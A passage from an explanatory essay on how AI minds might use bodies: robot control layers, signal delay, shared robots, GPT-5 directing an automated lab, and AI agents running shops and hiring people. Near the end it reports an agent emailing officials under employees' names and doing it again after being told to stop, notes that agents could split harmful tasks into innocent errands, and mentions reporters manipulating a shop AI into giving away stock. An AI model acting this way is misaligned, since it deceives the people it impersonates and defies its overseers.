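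This arrangement would also suit a kilo-em, as long as its computer was near enough for signals to arrive in time. Hanson's 1992 idea of a brain inside a tiny skull would require computers far beyond any that exist, but his later idea of operating bodies from a distance fits today's small robots much better. For a large mind, a tiny body is most useful as a tool that can swim or fly to reach a cell, a flower or a gap in some rubble. The mind can then switch to a different body for the next job.

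## Running a body from a distance and sharing it

A person-sized robot, unlike a very small one, can carry a fairly capable computer, so its owner can choose how much of the mind to run on board. This choice affects how quickly the robot reacts, how long its battery lasts and how easily several minds can share it.

### Layers of control

A robot carrying a bowl across a kitchen needs a new goal every few seconds, new arm positions many times a second, and corrections to its balance even more often. Engineers therefore usually divide the work between a large, slow model and smaller, faster ones.

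Figure's *Helix* describes such a system for the upper body of a humanoid robot. A model with 7 billion parameters processes the camera images and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and condenses them into a list of numbers that represents what the robot should do. A network with only 80 million parameters combines this list with the latest images and sends new positions to the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. It uses the most recent list it has, without waiting for the large model to produce a new one. Both models run inside the robot, each on its own low-power graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models.

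Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents a later version that also controls the legs. It adds a third network, with 10 million parameters, that adjusts the joints a thousand times a second to handle balance and contact. This network replaced more than 100,000 lines of hand-written code. In a demonstration, the robot emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without help, though one success doesn't show how reliably it can do this.

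Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes how Google DeepMind adds a slower layer at the top. This layer is a reasoning model that talks to people, divides a job of several minutes into steps and checks whether each step has worked. A separate robot control model produces the movements, so the reasoning model can spend a second or more on a decision while the robot finishes a step.

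Engineers can also put different layers in different places. In the first Gemini Robotics, most of the control model ran in a data centre and a small part ran on the robot. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the remote part responded in under 160 milliseconds, and the whole system took about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into movement commands. Each response contained a series of commands, so the robot still received the equivalent of 50 a second. But by the end of each series, the robot is acting on an old image.

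### How far away the mind can be

If a mind is to control a body without noticing a delay, a signal must travel to the body and back within the mind's reaction time. The speed of light sets the limit:

greatest distance = (speed of light × human reaction time) / (2 × speed of the mind)

Light travels 30,000 kilometres in a human reaction time of 0.1 seconds, so a human-speed mind can be up to 15,000 kilometres from its body if a signal must go there and back in that time. A kilo-em, an emulated mind running 1,000 times as fast, reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second, so its limit is 15 kilometres. Hanson gives the same limit for kilo-ems meeting in virtual reality. In the Future Thinkers interview *Robin Hanson*, he gave about 40 kilometres instead, but light covers only 30 kilometres in that time even in one direction, so 15 is the better figure. Light is about a third slower in glass fibre,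 which reduces the limits to roughly 10,000 and 10 kilometres.

Real connections are slower still. Some of the best measurements come from surgeons operating through robots in other cities. In *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, a randomised trial in China, the average round trip for a signal took 20 milliseconds to a hospital 1,000 kilometres away and 47.5 milliseconds to one 2,800 kilometres away. That is two and a half to three times as long as light would need in empty space. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports an average of 164 milliseconds for operations between Asia and the Middle East, over a round trip of 28,000 kilometres.

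Video processing and the robot's own movement often cause more delay than the network. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* measured 38 milliseconds for the network and another 41 for encoding, decoding and displaying the video. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* describes a test over 300 kilometres in which commands took 18 milliseconds but the video took 350. *Phone2Act* (2026) let a person guide a robot arm by moving a phone on the same WiFi network. The arm started moving 350 to 440 milliseconds after the phone did, mainly because of its inertia and the way its software smooths movements for safety. A controller near a robot that is slow to respond can therefore face a longer delay than a surgeon operating from another continent.

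Researchers disagree about how much delay a person can tolerate. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites experiments in which delays of 70 to 100 milliseconds measurably changed surgeons' performance, and delays of 100 to 150 milliseconds made the robot much harder to operate. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* cites earlier research in which surgeons did not notice delays below 200 milliseconds. The tolerable delay probably depends on the task, since a surgeon can work more slowly near a blood vessel, but a person using a robot to catch a falling cup has to react before it lands.

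Fast vehicles can tolerate less delay. According to Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance*, a signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the company's American assistance centres, and 250 milliseconds to centres abroad. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 4 metres during a round trip to an American centre, or 7 metres with a centre abroad. Waymo's remote staff therefore answer questions from the car's software, which can reject their advice. The company says it has never used remote driving on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A remote artificial mind could advise a robot in the same way, and a robot that can do more by itself can tolerate more delay.

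A kilo-em would find ordinary wireless links very slow. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) assume that a signal over WiFi 7 takes at least 2.5 milliseconds each way. The round trip would then take at least 5 milliseconds, which a kilo-em would experience as five seconds, even if its robot were in the same room. The fastest wired link they consider takes 0.05 milliseconds each way, so the round trip just matches the kilo-em's reaction time. A kilo-em would therefore need a cable or a better radio link to control a body directly without noticing a delay. Otherwise, it would have to leave quick movements to a program in the robot.

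### Robots that wait and robots that don't

When a trained model controls a robot from a distance, the effect of a delay depends on whether the robot stops to wait. *vla.cpp* (2026) tested an arm that made 25 small movements at 20 a second, then waited for the model to send the next 25. The wait lasted between 0.11 and 3.65 seconds, depending on the computer that ran the model. With the longest wait, the arm averaged only 5 movements a second instead of 17.7, so it works much more slowly even when nothing in the scene moves.

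A robot that keeps moving avoids the pauses but acts on outdated information. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that makes this less harmful. The large model is given both current and old images, and learns to help produce the right movement for the present moment with either. This encourages it to send information that stays valid for a while, such as which object to pick up. A small network on the robot supplies the details from the current camera image.

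With an extra second of delay, a real robot arm using this method succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts in a static scene and 7 of 10 in a changing one. A rival method, which predicts where the robot will be when the command arrives, failed every time. Ten attempts per scene is a small sample, but much larger tests in simulation showed a similar gap. With random delays of up to about two seconds, the new method succeeded in 64 to 78 percent of attempts, depending on the group of tasks, while the rival succeeded in at most 6 percent.

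### What an on-board computer buys and costs

Google DeepMind (2025) points out that a robot with its own computer can work where the connection is poor or missing. It can also correct its balance every millisecond, which is less time than a signal needs to cross a WiFi link. Camera images from someone's bedroom can stay on the robot, which helps protect privacy, though a manufacturer may still collect them for training. Remote helpers also raise privacy concerns. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey sees risks to privacy, safety and national security in their work, partly because some of them are overseas.

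An onboard computer uses power, gives off heat, and adds to the robot's weight and price. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a current robot computer, costs about $5,500 and can run on 70 watts, all of which becomes heat inside the robot. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which running the control model on board cut a robot's working time per charge by up to 45 percent.

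The on-board computer is also slower. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) measured how long various robot control models running on a Thor take to produce one series of movements. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 took 119 milliseconds, π0.5 took 405, and the slowest model took more than six seconds. A series can contain dozens of movements, so 405 milliseconds may be quick enough to keep an arm moving, but it is slow when the robot has to react to somebody bumping the table.

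Jiang and colleagues, at Nvidia, calculated how fast π0, an older model with 2.7 billion parameters, could run with ideal software. It would take about 53 milliseconds on a Thor and 3 on a B100, a data-centre chip. Including the network, the B100 would take 28 milliseconds over a 5G mobile connection and 73 over 4G, so a remote computer would be faster than the Thor over 5G but slower over 4G. Real software is slower. Adamopoulos and colleagues used a measured time of 156 milliseconds for π0 on a Thor, about three times the ideal, so a remote computer might be faster over 4G as well.

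A remote computer can also run a much larger model. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a B100 could run an 81-billion-parameter control model almost ten times a second, while a Thor does not have enough memory for it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) acknowledges that the company's on-board model has difficulty with tasks unlike those in its training and with robots that have many joints. The larger Gemini Robotics 2 can control a whole humanoid. But Figure's robots show that a humanoid's computer can run a model with several billion parameters, so the limit depends partly on how engineers divide the work.

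For most robots, it makes sense to keep balance and quick reactions on board and do the slower planning elsewhere. The robot must also be able to put down its load and stop safely if it loses its connection. *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy* reports that a disconnected cable interrupted one remote liver operation for about three minutes. In *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, a surgeon at the bedside took over because of a loose cable at the hospital, but a robot working alone would have nobody to take over.

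### One model for many robots

One remote computer can serve several robots. A robot running π0 might request new movements twice a second, and a powerful GPU needs only a small part of each half-second to compute them, so it can serve other robots in the remaining time. Using simulated requests, Adamopoulos and colleagues found that one GPU costing about $16,000 could serve an average of 20 robots, almost always answering each at least as fast as an onboard Thor would. Twenty Thors would cost $110,000, nearly seven times as much, though this comparison leaves out the cost of the rest of the server and the wireless network.

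Many more of the server's answers arrive late when slightly too many robots use it. With 18 robots running π0, 98 percent of answers arrived on time, but with 20 robots only 82 percent did. A simpler system for sharing the GPU answered none of the 20 robots' requests on time, because requests piled up faster than it could process them. A factory therefore has to plan for its busiest moments, or let each robot slow down safely when an answer is late.

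The server treats each request separately, and what one robot sees doesn't affect another robot's movements, so sharing a model in this way doesn't create a single mind with 20 bodies. Robots that each run their own copy of a model can also cooperate. Figure had two robots running identical copies of Helix put away groceries together, and told one to hand over a bag and the other to take it. Parada describes a more centralized arrangement, in which Google DeepMind's reasoning model lets different types of robot communicate and work on a job together.

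### Moving skills between robots

Robots that share a model can also share what they learn. Helix learned from about 500 hours of teleoperation by several people on several robots. At eight hours a day, one robot would need about two months to record that much, while 50 robots would need just over a day.

According to Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, robots of the same type differ slightly in how their cameras are aligned and their joints respond, which can make a shared model perform worse. Calibrating every robot in a large fleet by hand would take too long, so Figure trained a network to work out the position of a robot's hands from the robot's own camera images. Each robot can then correct for its differences while it works.

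Moving a skill to a different type of robot is harder. Google DeepMind tested its on-board model on two types that were not in its main training. Parada reports that the model can typically adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. With the most training tested, it succeeded in 53 percent of attempts on a robot called SO101 and 76 percent on one called Dexmate, while the previous version managed 7 and 33 percent. The new version learns to use an unfamiliar body faster, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from experience with other robots, because the two versions may differ in other ways. The new version also still fails too often on both robots to do useful work without more training.

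Experience from human bodies can help too. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that robots running Figure's newer Helix 2.5 tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were new to them, completing 56 percent of trials. A version trained without a dataset of human behaviour completed only 9 percent.

### Taking turns with one robot

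Different minds can also use the same robot one after another. *LA-IMR* (2025) describes CloudGripper, a rack of 32 small robot arms that researchers use over a network. Every arm sits in the same kind of enclosed cell with the same lighting, so a program written for one should work on the others with little change.

Sharing a robot spreads its fixed cost. A shop that leases a Digit for about $2,060 a week and needs it for only ten hours pays $206 per hour of work. If 12 shops could share it for ten hours each, the robot would work 120 hours and the cost would fall to $17 an hour. But if each shop needs a two-hour visit on five days a week, and moving the robot between shops takes an hour, one robot could serve only eight shops in the same 120 hours, at $26 per hour of work plus the cost of transport.

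The 12 shops can't share a robot if they all need it from six to eight every morning, when their deliveries arrive. They would then need 12 robots, and each shop would again pay $206 an hour.

Sharing a large pool of robots works better than sharing a single robot if people need them at unrelated times. Suppose each customer needs a robot a tenth of the time, at random. If ten customers share one robot, two or more will want it at once about 26 percent of the time. If a hundred customers share 17 robots, there will be enough about 99 percent of the time. The calculation doesn't hold for harvests, storms or the weeks before Christmas, when most customers need robots at the same time.

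### Whether to keep one body permanently

The clearest reason not to share a robot is that it has to be available immediately. A hospital might keep one ready to help patients who fall, even if it stands idle most of the day. But the hospital has to reserve only the robot, because any suitable software instance can do other work until someone falls and then take control of it.

Familiarity with a particular body or building is a weaker reason to keep the same instance in control. An instance that has learned about a stiff elbow joint or the layout of a ward can save this knowledge as data for the next instance. Some skills may be hard to separate from the rest of a model, but the operator can then copy the whole model.

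Security is a better argument for exclusive use. An earlier user could leave harmful software in a shared robot or keep images from its cameras. The operator can reset the software between users, as companies do with rented computers, but customers have to trust the operator to do it properly. A household might reasonably pay more for a robot that nobody else uses.

People may also want the same companion in the same body every day. An em might want its own body too, and pay for the hours the body sat idle, as people do with cars. Nothing suggests that today's trained models have a similar need.

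A mind gains most from staying with its body when no fast link could connect them at a distance. Light takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so a robot there needs enough intelligence on board to avoid rocks by itself. It could still receive a new mind from Earth by radio, if its computer were powerful enough to run one.

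## Using existing machines and hired people instead of a body

Sharing a robot lowers its cost, but somebody still has to buy it and keep it running. A software instance can often avoid this by using existing machines or paying people to do the work.

### Machines that already take orders

Many machines accept instructions as data. A computer-controlled milling machine cuts whatever shape a file describes. A building's control system sets the heating and locks the doors, and a self-driving taxi goes to the address a customer enters in an app. Software using these machines only has to specify a result, and the machine's own controllers handle the movement. But each machine does only what its designers planned for. A building's control system that can unlock the front door for a courier can't move a bicycle blocking the hallway.

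In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a much more ambitious use of existing machines. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. In this method, chemists break open bacteria and keep the liquid, called lysate, which can still make proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients. There are far too many combinations of ingredients to test them all.

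GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts. Each design filled a plastic plate that had 384 tiny wells, enough to test 78 mixtures four times each with room for controls. A checking program rejected designs that the laboratory could not carry out, and Ginkgo's software turned the rest into instructions for the machines. Robot arms and a track moved each plate between instruments that dispensed the liquids, kept the plate at 30 degrees Celsius, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contains more of it. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next plates.

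The "autonomous lab" still relied on people. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machines' procedures, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5 noted that identical mixtures gave inconsistent results, the staff changed some of the solutions so the machines could dispense them more accurately. They bought many of the extra ingredients GPT-5 suggested. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate. They also retested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes.

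In six rounds over six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates that GPT-5 had designed, with about 29,500 different mixtures. The whole project used more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors. In one, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and every well that should have held a test mixture contained only two sugars.

The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the $698 of the best published recipe, by Olsen and colleagues, and produced 27 percent more protein per litre. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from GPT-5. Lysate and DNA make up more than 90 percent of the cost of Olsen's recipe, and Ginkgo's procedure used smaller, fixed amounts of both. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that about half of the saving came from the higher yield and most of the rest from using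 less lysate and DNA. GPT-5 still had to find ingredients that worked well with those smaller amounts. But the biggest jump came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had the better lysate, the new DNA, internet access and Olsen's paper, so nobody can separate their effects. Smith and colleagues also report no comparison with chemists or an ordinary optimisation program using the same laboratory.

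The $422 figure comes from the tubes that people filled by hand. In the 384-well plates, the same mixture produced about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because it got less oxygen. When the researchers tried one of the other top mixtures on twelve more proteins, it produced enough of six for a standard laboratory test to detect.

Even with these reservations, GPT-5 directed a great deal of physical work without a body. The laboratory has robot arms, but GPT-5 never controlled their movements. It sent design files and got back measurements. Better thinking cannot shorten the 20-hour incubation, but the laboratory could run many mixtures at once.

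### Language models with ordinary robots

An AI can also use a robot that wasn't built for it, if it can work out how to connect to the robot and control it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a test of whether the company's model Claude could help people do this. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that costs $16,900 according to dev.ua's *Anthropic's Claude can now control a robot dog*. The teams had to make their robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own program, and finally without human steering.

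The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half the time. Its main advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some incorrect advice online, rejected the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. Once connected, the team without Claude was faster at writing a control program and at tracking the robot's position. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself. Because there was only one team on each side, one mistake could explain much of the difference.

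Ten months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* what a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, could do without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had Claude's help and 361 minutes for the team that didn't. The model available in 2025 had failed even to connect to the robot by itself. But Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but not precisely enough to bring it back.

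Nudging a ball requires constant small corrections, which language models are bad at. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had models directly control a simulated robot arm in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model succeeded 5.5 percent of the time, and many models never succeeded. The models were also too slow to balance a legged robot, which needs about 83 commands a second, because they produced only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers paused the simulation while the models worked, so the balance scores show what the models could do if they were much faster.

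The language models did much better when a robot control model proposed the arm's movements for them to accept or change. On familiar tasks, however, the control model did better alone than with any of the language models supervising it. Supervision helped only on new tasks that the control model could not do at all, and only with some of the stronger language models. Better information about the scene also helped. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten arm tasks was 6 percent without aids, and 32 percent when it could point at a spot in the camera image and learn what was there and how far away it was.

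Every model the researchers tried failed to walk a real Go2 robot one loop around the office corridors. One model classed a small bin as safely to the left, then walked the robot into it and dragged the bin a couple of metres. Another steered the robot towards a glass door that reflected its target.

Errands in a home or office also require some understanding of people. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested this with a small wheeled robot at Andon Labs, a start-up that studies AI systems in real settings. The models could command the robot to drive, turn, take a photo, go to a point on a map or send a message, so they needed no skill at controlling motors. The full job was to bring butter from the kitchen to someone elsewhere in the building. Five shorter tasks tested parts of this job, such as recognising which bag probably contained the butter.

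Each of six models tried every task five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 40 percent of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.1 37 percent and GPT-5 30 percent. Three people who steered the same robot through a web page, without knowing the building or the tasks in advance, averaged 95 percent. The top two models were only one attempt out of 30 apart, but the gap between models and people is too large to be luck. When the recipient had moved away from the place marked on the map, no model noticed and asked where they were. The models also tended to leave before anyone had taken the butter; Grok 4, for example, went back to its charger six seconds after announcing its arrival.

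A version of Gemini that Google had adapted for robots scored 27 percent, less than the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better, as they did at connecting to the robot dog. But the failed office loops suggest that navigating a building was still difficult for models in 2026.

### People as hands

Andon Labs also runs businesses in which an AI manages and people do the physical work. An early example was Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office. Andon Labs later helped set up another AI-run vending machine, which went bankrupt. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters from The Wall Street Journal had manipulated the AI into giving away all its stock.

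In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and it follows events in the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Human staff greet customers and restock the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

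Another agent, Mona, has done no better running a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona recruited for a barista position without help, posting the advertisement, reading the applications, interviewing candidates by phone and making the offers. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café took in more than $5,700 in the first weeks after it opened in mid-April, but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, mainly because of one-time setup costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI's tokens cost at least as much as customers spent.

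The lack of hands doesn't seem to be the main problem, since the baristas can make the coffee. Mona's best-known mistakes came from not knowing what was in the café. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. A robot with a camera might have seen that there was no stove, but so might an AI that had asked the baristas for a photo of the kitchen. Mona is also rarely available when something happens. Business Today (2026) reports that it works in cycles of about 30 minutes and is inactive in between.

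Luna's mistakes had even less to do with lacking a body. It wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and took no action beyond warnings and extra training while one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs then told it to look up its own rules. A robot manager with the same memory would presumably have forgotten the policy too. Neither business had a similar human-run business for comparison, so the losses may also reflect a poor location or a bad idea for a shop.

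Agents can also hire people for single jobs. TechStory reports that Luna used TaskRabbit and Yelp, two websites for finding tradespeople, to hire contractors to paint the walls and build furniture. RentAHuman, a website launched in 2026 specifically for AI agents, lets people list their skills and rates so that agents can book them. The large number of sign-ups shows that many people would like such work, but not how many jobs agents have ordered, how many were completed, or how many led to payment. One finished shop is better evidence than those sign-ups that an AI can get physical work done this way.

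Hired people sometimes lack the necessary skill, so the AI may have to explain the job. In the first round of Project Fetch, people with no robotics background got further with Claude's help, which suggests that this can work. But they were mostly programming, and Claude could read their code and error messages exactly. Someone who replaces a pump under an AI's guidance has to describe or film what is happening, and neither conveys how tight a bolt feels. The person also needs hands-on practice, which no explanation can replace. *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies* (Mueller, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2026) discusses devices that bypass explanation by contracting a person's muscles with electric current, but they raise problems of safety and consent.

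### The price of one errand

The cheapest option depends mostly on how often the work comes up. Suppose an AI manages a storage building and needs someone to photograph a damp patch in the basement. A person hired through an app might charge $40, including travel, and send the photo within an hour.

The building's owner could instead keep a Go2 there. If the robot lasts five years and needs $1,700 a year for repairs and a network connection, it costs about $5,100 a year. At one errand a week, that is $98 per errand. When the robot fails, the owner also has to pay a person to go, so the robot breaks even at:

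errands per year = yearly cost of the robot / (price of hiring a person × share of errands the robot completes)

A robot that never failed would break even with hiring a person at about 127 errands a year, or one every three days. If it completed only 40 percent of its errands, as the best model did on Butter-Bench, it would have to attempt almost 320 a year. A leased Digit, at $107,000 a year, would need more than seven errands a day even if it never failed. These prices are illustrative, but for an occasional errand, hiring a person would still be cheaper even at twice the price. If the basement already had a camera, the photo would cost almost nothing.

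The same person could also turn off a dripping tap, which a robot dog without an arm could not. The table compares the options more generally.

| | Existing machine | Hired person | Dedicated robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Usually a fee per job | Wage or fee, plus travel | Full cost even when idle |
| Speed | Fast at its own job, but may have a queue | Has to travel, then works at human speed | Can start at once, but often works slowly |
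| Dexterity | Excellent at its own job, none outside it | High almost everywhere | Still poor with unfamiliar objects |
| Reliability | High for standard jobs | Can notice bad instructions, but may be late or refuse | Good at repetition, poor in new situations |
| Legal responsibility | Mainly the machine's operator | Shared between the worker and whoever hires them | Mainly the owner or operator |
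| Scale | Depends on how many machines exist | Very large for simple work, small for rare skills | Someone has to build each robot |

Legal responsibility is simplest when a company employs the people who work with the AI. Andon Labs, not Luna, employs the staff of Andon Market and guarantees their pay. When Luna recommended dismissing the employee who was often late, people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. An agent that hires strangers for single jobs may have no company overseeing it. It could split a harmful task into errands that each look innocent, so none of the people involved would know what they were helping to do.

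An AI that relies on employees for physical work can also misuse their names. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did it again under another colleague's name.

Hiring people is the most scalable way for an agent to get simple physical work done, since it can in principle find someone in almost any city the same day. But the agent has to handle the hiring correctly. The agent Luna once tried to hire someone in Afghanistan for a shop in San Francisco, according to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026).

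### What hired people cannot supply

Paying people to wait is expensive. Keeping someone on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which would cost about $267,000 at the $30.50 an hour that Agility uses for comparison, or two and a half times the price of a leased Digit. A robot can be cheaper for a job that is mostly waiting, even if it works more slowly than a person, provided that it can do the job and something covers for it while it charges. A night porter who already works in the building may be cheaper still.

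People also respond too slowly for some jobs. Someone standing beside a leaking pipe needs a second or more to hear an instruction and act on it, while a motorised valve can start closing as soon as the signal arrives. To a kilo-em, a brain emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain, a ten-minute wait for a courier would feel like a week. It would have a much stronger reason than today's models to want machines it can control directly.

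Some places are too dangerous for people, such as a burning tunnel or a room with lethal radiation, and others are too small, such as a water pipe or a blood vessel. Machines already do some of the work in these places. Sewer inspection companies, for example, send cameras on wheels through the pipes, and an AI that needs to see inside a pipe once can hire one of these companies. It needs its own robot only if such jobs come up often or can't wait for the company to arrive.
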